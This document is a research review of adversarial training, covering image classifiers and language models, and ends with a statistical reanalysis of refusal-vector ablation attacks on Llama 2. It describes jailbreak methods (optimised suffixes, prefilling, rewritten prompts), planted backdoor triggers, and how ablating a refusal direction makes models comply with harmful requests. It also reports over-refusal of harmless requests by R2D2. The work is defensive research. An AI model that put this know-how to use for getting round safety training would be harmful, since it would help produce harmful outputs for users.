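The estimate of how much damage came from the hidden layers depends on which attack is used for comparison. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had already shown that many defences looked strong only because their developers had tested them badly. They combined four input attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counted an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeded. In all but one of 49 cases they measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported,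 by more than 10 points in 13 cases. None of the four attacks uses extra classifiers on hidden layers.

The table shows results that Yu and colleagues give for five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks they tested.

| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported | Under the ensemble | Under LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard input training | 53.29% | 49.21% | 49.11% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 40.22% | 39.81% |
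| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 36.02% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% |

The ensemble had already caused the large drops in accuracy. LAFEAT was stronger on all 20 networks, but by at most 2.26 points, and by about 0.1 points on the network with standard input training.

Hidden features account for only part of that small margin, because LAFEAT also improves on the standard attack in other ways, such as a better loss function. Yu and colleagues measured these effects separately on an input-trained network of their own. The standard attack left the network 47.06% accurate. LAFEAT reduced accuracy to 41.21% without hidden features and 41.05% with them, so hidden features contributed 0.16 of the 6.01 percentage points.

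LAFEAT often needed far fewer steps than other attacks to find a damaging image. Its most useful hidden layer was usually close to the output, whereas the attack by Kumari and colleagues worked best near the input. This difference may arise because LAFEAT uses the hidden layer only to find a promising direction and does not try to reproduce a particular hidden perturbation.

LAFEAT doesn't change the conclusion about whether defences do harm. Yu and colleagues did not run it on undefended networks, which already have almost no accuracy under ℓ∞ noise. A defence whose accuracy falls from 77.68% to 0.22% is worthless against this kind of attack, but it is hardly worse than no defence.

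### Training the hidden layers as well

If the later layers are fragile, a developer can adversarially train them too. Kumari and colleagues took networks already adversarially trained on perturbed images and fine-tuned them for a few more passes through the data. At each step, they perturbed the image and, separately, the activations at one chosen layer, then updated the network to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses. They called this latent adversarial training, a name also used in later work on language models.

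They fine-tuned two control networks, one with further input training and the other with random noise in place of the worst-case hidden perturbation. The table gives accuracy under the standard input attack, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on clean images after further input training and after latent training.

| Dataset | More input training | Random hidden noise | Latent training | Clean images |
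|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 46.99% | 53.84% | 87.27% → 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 22.44% | 27.03% | 60.38% → 60.94% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.58% | 54.69% | 60.23% | 91.88% → 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 17.52% | 18.81% | 22.00% | 91.83% → 89.86% |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 93.59% | 94.21% | 98.40% → 98.38% |

Random noise made almost no difference except on Restricted ImageNet, where it added about 1 point, so the gain must come mainly from choosing hidden perturbations that raise the loss. Searching carefully for these perturbations also matters. When Kumari and colleagues replaced the search with a single gradient step on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack reached only 48.83%.

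The figures are for the best layer on each dataset, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit. On CIFAR-10, though, picking one of four layers at random at each training step worked nearly as well, with 53.50% accuracy under attack. Training helped more as the chosen layer got deeper, until near the end of the network. This roughly matches the earlier finding that the late parts get weaker with depth and then recover.

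Latent training also made most of the late parts more robust to hidden perturbations. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because the test used the same kind of perturbation as the training. It says little about whether the network would be robust to hidden perturbations found in another way, such as by computing a difference of means.

Kumari and colleagues also noticed that image perturbations computed on a latent-trained network transferred to other networks about 1% better than those computed on input-trained ones. This is relevant to the claim that a defence can strengthen the attacker's tool, but the effect is small and they did not investigate it further.

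Croce and Hein's re-test reduced the latent-trained CIFAR-10 network's lead over the original network by Mądry and colleagues from 6 points to about 5. Under their ensemble of attacks, the latent-trained network's accuracy fell from a reported 53.04% to 49.12%, and the original network's fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The gradient-free attack alone left the latent-trained network 58.20% accurate, so it was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. It had been stronger than them against the MNIST networks that masked their gradients.

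But another group's network with standard input training, listed in the first row of the LAFEAT table, scored 49.25% in the same re-test. The benefit of latent training was thus no bigger than the difference between two networks with only input training, so developers could get the same robustness to image perturbations without latent training.

In a related experiment, Yu and colleagues attached small classifiers to the hidden layers during input training and trained them, along with the network's final output, on the attacked images. Accuracy under LAFEAT rose even less, from 41.05% to 41.26%, although accuracy on clean images rose from 79.56% to 83.53%.

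Casper and colleagues got more favourable results. They fine-tuned a network on full-size ImageNet photographs and tested it with 18 attacks not used in training. At every trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, a latent-trained network outperformed those trained on input perturbations or random hidden noise.

### Hidden perturbations as a way to save time

Searching for a worst-case perturbation takes several gradient computations per training step. Taking a single large gradient step instead is faster, but the network may then learn to resist only single-step perturbations and suddenly lose its robustness to all others. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) perturbs hidden-layer activations during training to prevent this.

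Computing the gradient for the image also yields the gradients for the hidden layers, because the calculation runs backwards through the network. Park and Lee therefore perturb the image and two hidden layers at once, with almost no extra computation. At each of these layers, they move every activation by a fixed amount η in whichever direction raises the loss.

For small perturbations, this approximately adds η‖∇L‖₁ to the loss at each perturbed layer, where ∇L is the gradient with respect to that layer's activations and the norm sums its absolute values. For example, with a gradient of (0.3, −0.2) and η = 0.1, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1) raises the loss by 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. Training then favours networks with small gradients at those layers. Park and Lee argue that the loss of such a network is closer to linear around each image, so a single step better approximates the worst perturbation.

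The table gives accuracy under Croce and Hein's ensemble. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, several steps | 48.65% | 26.00% | 18.78% | 383 minutes |
| Input, one step | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.63% | 101 minutes |
| Input and hidden layers, one step | 44.62% | 23.02% | 16.38% | 105 minutes |

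Hidden perturbations kept single-step training from failing, though the slower method was still 2 to 4 points better. Park and Lee attacked the trained networks only by perturbing the input image, so these figures measure how hidden perturbations in training affect robustness to input attacks, not how well the hidden layers resist a direct attack.

Park and Lee's results depended heavily on which layers they perturbed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.62% when they perturbed the image and two early layers, but 0.00% when they perturbed the image and two deeper layers, the same as when they perturbed only the image. Perturbing all four layers gave 43.58%. Kumari and colleagues had found deeper layers more useful, but they started from networks that were already robust and used a more thorough search. Which layers are useful may therefore depend on the form of latent training.

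## Language models trained against embedding and latent perturbations

An image has one correct label, so an adversary only has to make the classifier output a different one. A language model can refuse or comply with a harmful request in many different words. Most adversarial training methods for language models therefore start from a harmful request x and two example answers, a refusal y and a harmful answer z. The methods differ in what the adversary may change and in whether it tries to make the model produce z.

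### Prompts optimised during training

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 in 2024, together with the HarmBench test set. It trains a model against attacks made of real text. The adversary appends a string of tokens to x and adjusts the string to make z more likely. Let x̂ be the request with the string attached, and p(y | x̂) the probability that the model answers it with y. The developer changes the weights to reduce the sum of three losses:

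- −log p(y | x̂), which is low when the model is likely to refuse despite the string.
- −log(1 − p(z | x̂)), which is low when the model is unlikely to give the harmful answer.
- −log p(answer | request) on ordinary requests, which keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

If a model under attack refuses with probability 0.2 and gives the harmful answer with probability 0.7, the first two losses are 1.61 and 1.20. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.05.

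R2D2 keeps each string for several training steps to save time, but Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that a full run still takes about 166 million passes through the network. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a blunt request for bomb-making instructions but agreed to a polite one. The model had partly learned to refuse commands because most of HarmBench's harmful requests are blunt commands.

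Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because many of them leave out the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. The model refused far more often when the template was present.

### Perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues kept the general form of R2D2's objective but let the adversary perturb the embeddings instead of appending text. For each harmful request, the adversary takes ten gradient steps that make z more likely, keeping the change at each token position within a limit. The developer then updates the weights to make y more likely and z less likely under that perturbation. The training data contain seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Xhonneux and colleagues limited how far training could push the two safety losses, because models otherwise tended to stop answering harmless requests.

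They also tried a version that needs no ordinary examples. It compares the model in training, p, with a frozen copy of the original, p₀, and computes

m = log[p(y | x, δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log[p(z | x, δ) / p₀(z | x)].

The perturbation δ affects only p. The loss is (m − 1/(2β))², so training moves the margin m toward a fixed value instead of making the refusal ever more likely. With β = 0.25, the target is m = 2. The odds of the refusal against the harmful answer under attack should then be e² (about 7.4) times the odds in the original model without an attack.

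The table shows how often each attack succeeded on 40 harmful requests. The first column of figures instead shows how often the model answered 40 harmless requests, all phrased as commands.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Optimised string | Genetic search over prompts | Prompts rewritten by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, undefended | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, embedding training | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
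| R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, undefended | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, embedding training | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, undefended | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, embedding training | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, fixed-margin version | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's text gives 40% instead of 60% for R2D2 against rewritten prompts. With either figure, R2D2 withstood the attack used in its training much better than it withstood rewritten prompts. Embedding training had the same weakness on Mistral and Phi-3-Mini, where rewritten prompts succeeded about as often after this training as before it.

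No attack in the table succeeded more often after training. But outside the table, when the researchers reworded the harmful requests politely, the Gemma model trained with the fixed-margin loss complied with 10% of them, compared with 5% for the undefended model, a difference of two requests.

The perturbations caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with similar losses but no adversary, the success rate of optimised strings changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

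### Latent training without a harmful target

A developer needs an example of a harmful answer to steer a model towards one. Casper and colleagues wanted protection against failures for which no example exists, so they used an untargeted adversary, which perturbs hidden activations to raise the loss on the correct output rather than to produce a particular wrong output.

They tested this on three tasks. In each, they planted eight trojans in a network, then fine-tuned it on clean data without the triggers. They compared latent perturbations with perturbations of the input (the embeddings, for text) and with random noise in the hidden layer. For each method, they varied the perturbation size and training length to produce a range of trade-offs between clean and robust performance. They plotted the best trade-offs as a curve and measured how much each method increased the area under it.

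| Task | Layer perturbed | Extra gain over input or embedding training, new attacks | Extra gain, trojan removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | after the last convolutional block | 68% | 68% for patch triggers, 1.5% for natural ones |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries in text | 3 of 24 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The advantage was large for photographs and very small for text. The third task was text generation with Llama 2 7B, perturbed at layer 4 of 32, and the results were mixed. Casper and colleagues first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, and planted trojans that made it output a nonsensical sentence in response to a keyword. They then fine-tuned it on desirable texts alone. For the same trojans, latent training removed them better than embedding training with one dataset and worse with another. In some runs the trojans became more firmly established,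 which also happened with random noise, so the effect was not specific to adversarial training.

Casper and colleagues chose the layers by trying several. For the injury classifier, most early layers worked fairly well and the third worked best. Perturbing the residual stream also worked better than perturbing the quantities the attention mechanism computes from it. They concluded that latent training often helps but is harder to configure than embedding training, partly because the size of a latent perturbation has no obvious meaning.

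None of these tests involved attacks on hidden activations, because Casper and colleagues' threat model excluded attackers who could make them. They regarded white-box latent attacks as a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and warned that a model robust to latent perturbations could give people a false sense of security.

### Latent training with a harmful target

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had a more specific aim. They wanted to suppress known kinds of bad behaviour that survive ordinary fine-tuning. Their adversary looks for a hidden perturbation that minimises

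−log p(z | x, δ) − log(1 − p(y | x, δ)),

subject to a limit on the length of δ. The model then learns to minimise the same expression with y and z swapped, plus a term that preserves its behaviour on ordinary requests. The adversary usually perturbs the residual stream at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit. It acts only on the tokens of the prompt and leaves those of the answer alone, since adversary and model are working towards different answers.

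An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, and a model that learns to resist this may still be easy to steer towards a harmful answer. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B, untargeted training was about as good as targeted training, or slightly worse, against most attacks. It was much worse against optimised strings and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues. However, it did less damage to general performance.

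The main experiment on Llama 3 8B compared refusal training without an adversary with refusal training that perturbed both embeddings and hidden layers.

| | Undefended | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | |
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompts rewritten by a language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
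| Optimised string, older search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised string, newer search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus optimised string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| **Ordinary performance** | | | |
| General knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Conversation score (0 to 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The model became more robust but scored 2.5 points lower on general knowledge. Because the last column combines two kinds of perturbation, it doesn't show how much the latent part contributed. On Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone and found that adding latent ones gave the best average robustness. But the conversation score fell to 0.586, compared with 0.622 for embedding perturbations alone and 0.633 for the undefended model. The combined method used less than 1/700 of R2D2's passes through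 the network and about 1/36 of its GPU time.

The success rates depend heavily on which grader judges the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated grader and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes it counted were false positives. With a second grader, from HarmBench, the measured success rate of rewritten prompts against the undefended Llama 3 was 54.0% instead of 8.9%. The defences ranked similarly under both graders, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual percentages.

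Another experiment used five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, another name for trojans. A secret keyword made each model give harmful help. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors without using the keywords. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, with and without latent perturbations, and scored the results with a separate model that gives safer answers a higher score. For four of the backdoors, the average score in the presence of the keyword was as follows:

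| Backdoor | Before | Preference training | With latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Preference training alone made the fifth backdoor worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues added latent perturbations and also trained on another team's guesses at the keyword, that model scored 2.4. Latent perturbations generally lowered general knowledge scores by less than 1 point, although one model trained on guessed keywords lost 2.3 points. These results are much clearer than those Casper and colleagues obtained for text. The experiments differ in several ways, but a likely reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary had examples of harmful text to aim for.

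The final experiments tested ways to make models forget knowledge. One method trains a model to perform badly on texts about dangerous biology. It reduced Zephyr 7B's score on a multiple-choice test from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding latent perturbations reduced it further to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But at most 20 further training steps on the same two examples raised the score to 63.0% for the model trained without latent perturbations and 55.4% for the model trained with them. On average across the biology and cybersecurity tests, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for forgetting methods without latent perturbations and 59.9% for methods with them.

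In the experiments on forgetting the Harry Potter books, latent perturbations gave similar benefits but with a somewhat larger loss of general knowledge. Under prompts designed to bring the knowledge of the books back, they lowered a familiarity score from 0.066 to 0.034, compared with 0.463 for the original model. The general knowledge score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

Sheshadri and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) hoped that latent training would remove the parts of a model responsible for bad behaviour. They say their results support this idea but do not confirm it. However, the retraining results suggest that much of the knowledge remained in the weights, at least in the forgetting experiments.

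### Work from 2025 and 2026

*MixAT* trains a model on both perturbed embeddings and discrete attacks, which change the text itself. It argues that training on either kind alone limits how well a model resists other attacks, and reports that the mixture produced considerably more robust models than earlier methods.

Why training on perturbed embeddings should help against real text at all was unclear until *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offered an explanation for a simplified model. In this model, a prompt consists of N solved examples of a linear regression problem and one unsolved one. A linear transformer, which leaves out the nonlinear steps of a real one, has to predict the missing answer. During training, the adversary moves the embedding of each example by at most ε. At test time, an attacker moves the inputs of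 the last M examples by at most ρ. The expected error under attack is then at most

O[(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)] + O(1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input along different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. The symbol O hides constant factors.

Training with a larger ε lowers this upper limit on the error. With two singular values of 1, the fraction is 2/(1 + ε⁴), which falls from 1 at ε = 1 to about 0.12 at ε = 2. Uneven singular values raise the fraction. At ε = 1, it is 82/2 = 41 for the values 3 and 1, but only 32/17 ≈ 1.9 for 2 and 2. However, part of the limit doesn't depend on ε, and reducing an upper limit doesn't prove that the error itself falls.

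Fu and Wang used the result to design a new method, which adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values, β Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is their mean. On Llama 2 7B, optimised strings succeeded 41.0% of the time against the undefended model, 23.6% after embedding training and 15.6% with the penalty added. A measure of answer quality fell from 86.7% to 67.5% after embedding training and to 65.8% with the penalty. On Llama 3.1 8B, the penalty reduced quality more, from 45.7% to 29.7%.

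These experiments are weak evidence for the theory. Fu and Wang also gave the safety loss a different weight in the new method, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 had little systematic effect, which is surprising if the penalty matters. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser rescales the gradients, which cancels much of the change.

In July 2026, He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to make latent training cheaper for language models that classify text. They freeze the original weights and train only a small correction to the hidden activations. At a chosen layer, it replaces an activation h with

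h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R are a few perpendicular unit vectors. The correction replaces the part of h along these vectors, Rh, with a learned value, Wh + b. If R has a single row r, and W and b are zero, the formula becomes h − r(r·h), which is exactly ablation. The defence therefore edits activations with the same kind of operation as the attack, though He and colleagues apply it at one layer and train it to undo damage.

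He and colleagues found that correcting only the last token isn't enough. If the last token gives 30% of its attention to the one before it, 30% of what that token passes on, including the effects of a perturbation, reaches the last position. They therefore correct a stretch of tokens at the end of the prompt. The correction worked poorly in late layers and better in early or middle ones. To save more time, they compute the perturbations on a copy of the network with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed. Together, these changes reduced the computation per training step by 29.6% on average and the trainable parameters to 0.0118% of the total, with what the paper calls a moderate loss of robustness.

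### From these perturbations to ablation

Almost all of these evaluations attacked the models through text. Sheshadri and colleagues also changed the weights in their retraining test, but did not edit activations when testing the trained models. Xhonneux and colleagues came closest to attacking activations when they tested models with perturbed embeddings. The trained models were more robust than the undefended ones when the perturbations stayed within the size limit used in training, but perturbations without a limit broke every model.

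Ablation has no size limit either, and none of these training objectives includes removing one fixed direction at every layer and token position. The targeted adversary comes closest, since it could subtract the refusal direction, but it acts at only a few layers and only on the prompt, while ablation continues as the model writes its answer.

This difference could let a model do well in training and still fail under ablation. Suppose a harmful request gives an activation a component of 5 along the refusal direction, and the adversary removes all of it at one layer. If three later layers each add 2, the component reaches 6 by the end and the model refuses. Training would reward this solution. Ablation, however, removes each addition as soon as a layer makes it, so the component stays at zero.

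A model could also learn to rely on several directions for refusal, so that it still refuses when an attacker ablates one of them. Both solutions lower the training loss, and the objective doesn't favour the one that would withstand ablation.

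## Llama 2 attacked with its own and borrowed refusal vectors

Abbas and colleagues expected latent training to spread refusal over several directions, so that ablating one of them would do less damage. They tested this on three versions of Llama 2 7B: the chat model as Meta released it, a version with embedding training and a version with latent training. When each version was attacked with its own refusal vector, the latent-trained one refused least often. But its vector was unusually damaging and lowered refusal in the other two versions as well. The own-vector comparison therefore reflects both how well a model resists ablation and how damaging its vector is.

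Abbas and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a 2025 workshop on trust in language models. Their advisers included Casper and Arditi, whose papers had supplied the training method and the attack.

### Three versions of one model

The released model had only Meta's safety fine-tuning. The researchers made the other two versions by training adapters, small sets of weights added to the original ones, with code published by Casper and colleagues. The adversary perturbed the embeddings in one version and the residual stream at layer 4 of 32 in the other, with a limit on the perturbation's length in both.

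They used layer 4 because Casper and colleagues had got their best results there when making Llama 2 forget undesirable text and trojans. Nobody had chosen the layer with ablation in mind. The adversary was also untargeted, so the experiment doesn't show how the targeted latent training of Sheshadri and colleagues would have fared.

Both trained versions went through extra fine-tuning, so they differ from the released model in more than the perturbations. Abbas and colleagues do not name the texts they used. The choice could matter, because earlier work that Arditi and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the texts are harmless. A fourth version, fine-tuned on the same texts without an adversary, would have shown how much of any change came from the texts alone. Casper and colleagues included a similar control in their experiments, with random perturbations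 in place of the adversary's. Without such a control, embedding and latent training can be compared more cleanly with each other than with the released model, provided that both used the same texts.

### Running and scoring the attack

Abbas and colleagues computed each refusal vector from 100 harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset and 100 harmless ones in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". They recorded the activations at layer 14, which Arditi and colleagues had chosen for the released model after comparing candidate vectors from all its layers. An earlier forum post about the same experiment, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, reports that results stopped changing much once about 100 examples were used to compute a vector. The differences between the vectors are therefore unlikely to be due to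 too few examples.

The researchers then ablated the vector at every layer and token position while the model answered 520 harmful requests. Of these, 420 came from the part of AdvBench not used for the vectors, and GPT-4 wrote the other 100.

To count refusals, they first searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. This proved unreliable, so they read all the answers themselves. Arditi and colleagues give examples of how such a search can fail. One altered model opened with a standard refusal and then gave the harmful outline anyway. Another, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Because some answers are neither, a refusal rate of 20% does not mean that the attack produced harmful answers 80% of the time.

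### Refusal rates under each vector

The table gives the share of the 520 requests that each version still refused.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Own vector | Released model's vector | Latent-trained model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 20.38% | 20.38% | 10.77% |
| Embedding-trained | 38.08% | 24.04% | 13.65% |
| Latent-trained | 16.92% | 25.77% | 16.92% |

The table contains seven separate tests. Two figures appear twice because attacking the released model with its own vector is the same test as attacking it with the "released model's vector", and the same is true of the latent-trained model.

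The released model failed to refuse 79.62% of the requests under its own vector, close to the 79.9% compliance that Arditi and colleagues had measured for the same model on HarmBench without the system prompt. They measured far less compliance with the system prompt. The match is this close partly by luck, because the two studies used different requests and scoring. Still, it suggests that Abbas and colleagues reproduced the attack properly and probably ran it without the system prompt, which they do not mention.

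In the own-vector column, the embedding-trained model refuses most often and the latent-trained model least often. In the other two columns, where all three models are attacked with the same vector, the latent-trained model refuses most often and the released model least often.

Each row compares vectors on a single model. In every row, the latent-trained model's vector leaves the fewest refusals. The refusal rate with this vector is lower than with the released model's vector by 9.61 points on the released model, 10.39 on the embedding-trained model and 8.85 on the latent-trained model. Because these differences are similar, it is reasonable to treat a vector's strength and a model's resistance as roughly separate quantities.

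### Separating the vector from the model

Let U be the released model and L the latent-trained one, with refusal vectors u and l. As before, R(M, v) is the share of harmful requests that model M still refuses after ablation with vector v. The own-vector comparison changes the model and the vector at the same time, but one can split it into two steps:

R(L, l) − R(U, u) = [R(L, u) − R(U, u)] + [R(L, l) − R(L, u)]

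The first bracket keeps the released model's vector and changes the model. The second keeps the latent-trained model and changes the vector. With the figures from the table, this gives

(25.77 − 20.38) + (16.92 − 25.77) = 5.39 − 8.85 = −3.46.

The latent-trained model resisted the same vector better by 5.39 points, but the attacker gained 8.85 points from the stronger vector, so the model ended up 3.46 points behind.

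One could also change the vector before the model. The released model then loses 9.61 points with the stronger vector, and switching to the latent-trained model recovers 6.15 of them. The sizes of the two effects depend slightly on the order, but both orders show a more resistant model and a more damaging vector.

R(U, l) is about half of R(U, u), which is good evidence that latent training made the attacker's tool stronger, but poor evidence that it made the model itself weaker. An attacker who has both models can use l instead of u to cut the released model's refusal rate from 20.38% to 10.77%. Keeping the latent-trained model private would not reliably protect the released one, because anyone with the released weights could in principle carry out the latent training themselves.

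If attackers can use any vector in the table, the fair comparison is between the lowest refusal rates in each row, which are 10.77% for the released model, 13.65% for the embedding-trained model and 16.92% for the latent-trained model. Latent training does best on this measure, but the advantage has little practical use because even the latent-trained model failed to refuse 83% of the requests.

### How firm the differences are

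Abbas and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 16.91% to 23.85% for the released model under its own vector and 13.71% to 20.13% for the latent-trained model under its own. The intervals overlap. That alone does not settle the matter, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant. A direct test divides the difference by its standard error, which one gets by combining the standard errors of the two rates:

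z = 3.46 / √(1.77² + 1.64²) ≈ 1.4

A difference conventionally counts as statistically significant when z is above 1.96, which chance alone would exceed about one time in 40 in each direction. Here z is 1.4, so the difference is not significant, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from an 8-point deficit for the latent-trained model to a 1-point advantage. The next table applies the same calculation to the other comparisons.

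| Comparison | Difference in refusal rate | z |
|---|---|---|
| **Latent-trained against released model** | | |
| Each under its own vector | −3.46 points | 1.4 |
| Both under the released model's vector | +5.39 | 2.1 |
| Both under the latent-trained model's vector | +6.15 | 2.9 |
| **Latent-trained against embedding-trained model** | | |
| Each under its own vector | −21.16 | 7.9 |
| Both under the released model's vector | +1.73 | 0.6 |
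| Both under the latent-trained model's vector | +3.27 | 1.5 |
| **Latent-trained model's vector against released model's vector** | | |
| On the released model | −9.61 | 4.3 |
| On the embedding-trained model | −10.39 | 4.3 |
| On the latent-trained model | −8.85 | 3.5 |

Apart from the large gap between the latent-trained and embedding-trained models when each is attacked with its own vector, the best-supported finding is that the latent-trained model's vector makes a strong attack. There is moderate evidence that the latent-trained model resists the same vector better than the released model. It is unclear whether it also resists better than the embedding-trained model.

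These tests treat the two sets of answers as independent, although every model answered the same 520 requests. A paired test would count only the requests on which two models disagree. Under their own vectors, the released model refused 106 requests and the latent-trained model 88. If k of these were the same requests, the models disagreed on 194 − 2k, and

z = 18 / √(194 − 2k).

If the two models' refusals overlapped only by chance, k would be about 18 and z would again be about 1.4. If they refused at least 55 of the same requests, z would exceed 1.96 and the deficit would be statistically significant. Two versions of one model may well refuse many of the same requests. The paper gives only totals, so the 3.46-point deficit remains unproven, though the full data might confirm it.

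The gap is only 18 answers out of 520, so scoring mistakes could also matter. Scoring the answers by hand is probably more accurate than searching them for phrases, but Abbas and colleagues do not report whether two readers would have agreed on the unclear cases.

### Why the embedding-trained model looked strong

The two trained models clearly differed when each was attacked with its own refusal vector. The embedding-trained model refused 38.08% of the time, more than twice as often as the latent-trained one. Taken alone, this would suggest that embedding training is a much better defence against ablation.

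The embedding-trained model's row shows otherwise. Its refusal rate fell to 24.04% under the released model's vector and to 13.65% under the latent-trained model's. An attacker who had the embedding-trained model would therefore do better with either borrowed vector than with the one computed from the model itself. Its lead over the released model splits up in the same way as before:

38.08 − 20.38 = (24.04 − 20.38) + (38.08 − 24.04) = 3.66 + 14.04 = 17.70.

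Attacking both models with the released model's vector reduces the difference between them from 17.70 points to 3.66, which is not statistically significant (z is about 1.4). The other 14.04 points arise because the embedding-trained model's own vector is weaker.

Gradient masking caused a similar problem in Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifiers. Their gradients were a poor guide to the most damaging direction, as the difference of mean activations is for the embedding-trained Llama 2. In both cases, an attack computed from the defended model understates its vulnerability, and an attack from another source reveals it. An evaluator who ran only own-vector attacks would have ranked these three models in nearly the reverse order of their worst results.

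Abbas and colleagues did not test the embedding-trained model's vector on the other two models, which leaves out two of the nine combinations of model and vector. If that vector lowers refusal by the same 14 points less than the released model's vector on every model, the released model would still refuse about 34% of requests and the latent-trained model about 40%. The latent-trained model would then have the highest refusal rate under every vector. This is only an extrapolation from the regular pattern in the other figures, and the two missing tests would be easy to run.

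### Vectors from other layers

The main comparison uses vectors from layer 14. Latent training might have moved refusal to another layer, so that layer 14 no longer gave the best vector for the latent-trained model. Abbas and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on each version using its own vectors from the other layers. They report that layer 14 remained the most effective for all three versions and conclude that latent training did not substantially shift refusal between layers.

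Ablation at layers 2 to 4 made the latent-trained model give many invalid answers. In a reply under the forum post, the researchers added that all the answers were invalid at layers 2 and 3. A vector that breaks the model in this way is of no use to an attacker who wants harmful answers.

The researchers say that the training at layer 4 might explain the trouble at that layer, but they have no clear explanation for layers 2 and 3. The difference of means at those layers may have little to do with refusal. The researchers found that activations on harmful and harmless requests separated at much later layers in the latent-trained model than in the other two versions. Where the two groups hardly differ, the difference of their means may reflect some unrelated feature of the requests, which the model may need to write coherent text.

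According to another reply under the forum post, about 7% of the latent-trained model's answers at layer 4 were refusals, 25% were invalid, and the rest were valid answers that did not refuse. The refusal rate at layer 14 was much higher, at 16.92%, so the claim that layer 14 was the most effective cannot mean that it left the fewest refusals.

Layer 14 may still have given the attacker more usable answers than layer 4. At layer 4, about 68% of the answers were valid and did not refuse. At layer 14, 83% did not refuse, though some of these may have been invalid. Layer 14 therefore gave more usable answers unless more than 15% of its answers were invalid. That seems unlikely, because the researchers describe the high rates at layers 2 to 4 as anomalous.

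Judged by refusals alone, however, the layer 4 result would change the ranking of worst cases, because the latent-trained model's lowest refusal rate would be about 7%, below the released model's 10.77%. Abbas and colleagues report no test of the layer 4 vector on the other two models. If it lowered their refusal rates even further, the latent-trained model could still rank first. The safest conclusion is that the latent-trained model was the most resistant to layer 14 vectors, both its own and borrowed, since that is the only layer for which anyone has compared the models under a common vector.

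### Two accounts of the same results

The researchers summarized their results differently in the forum post and the later paper. In the post, which they described as work in progress, they called the latent-trained model "the most robust out of the three". In the paper's abstract, they wrote that latent-trained models "become more vulnerable to self-generated vectors" than the other two. Both texts give the same refusal rates for the three models when each is attacked with its own vector.

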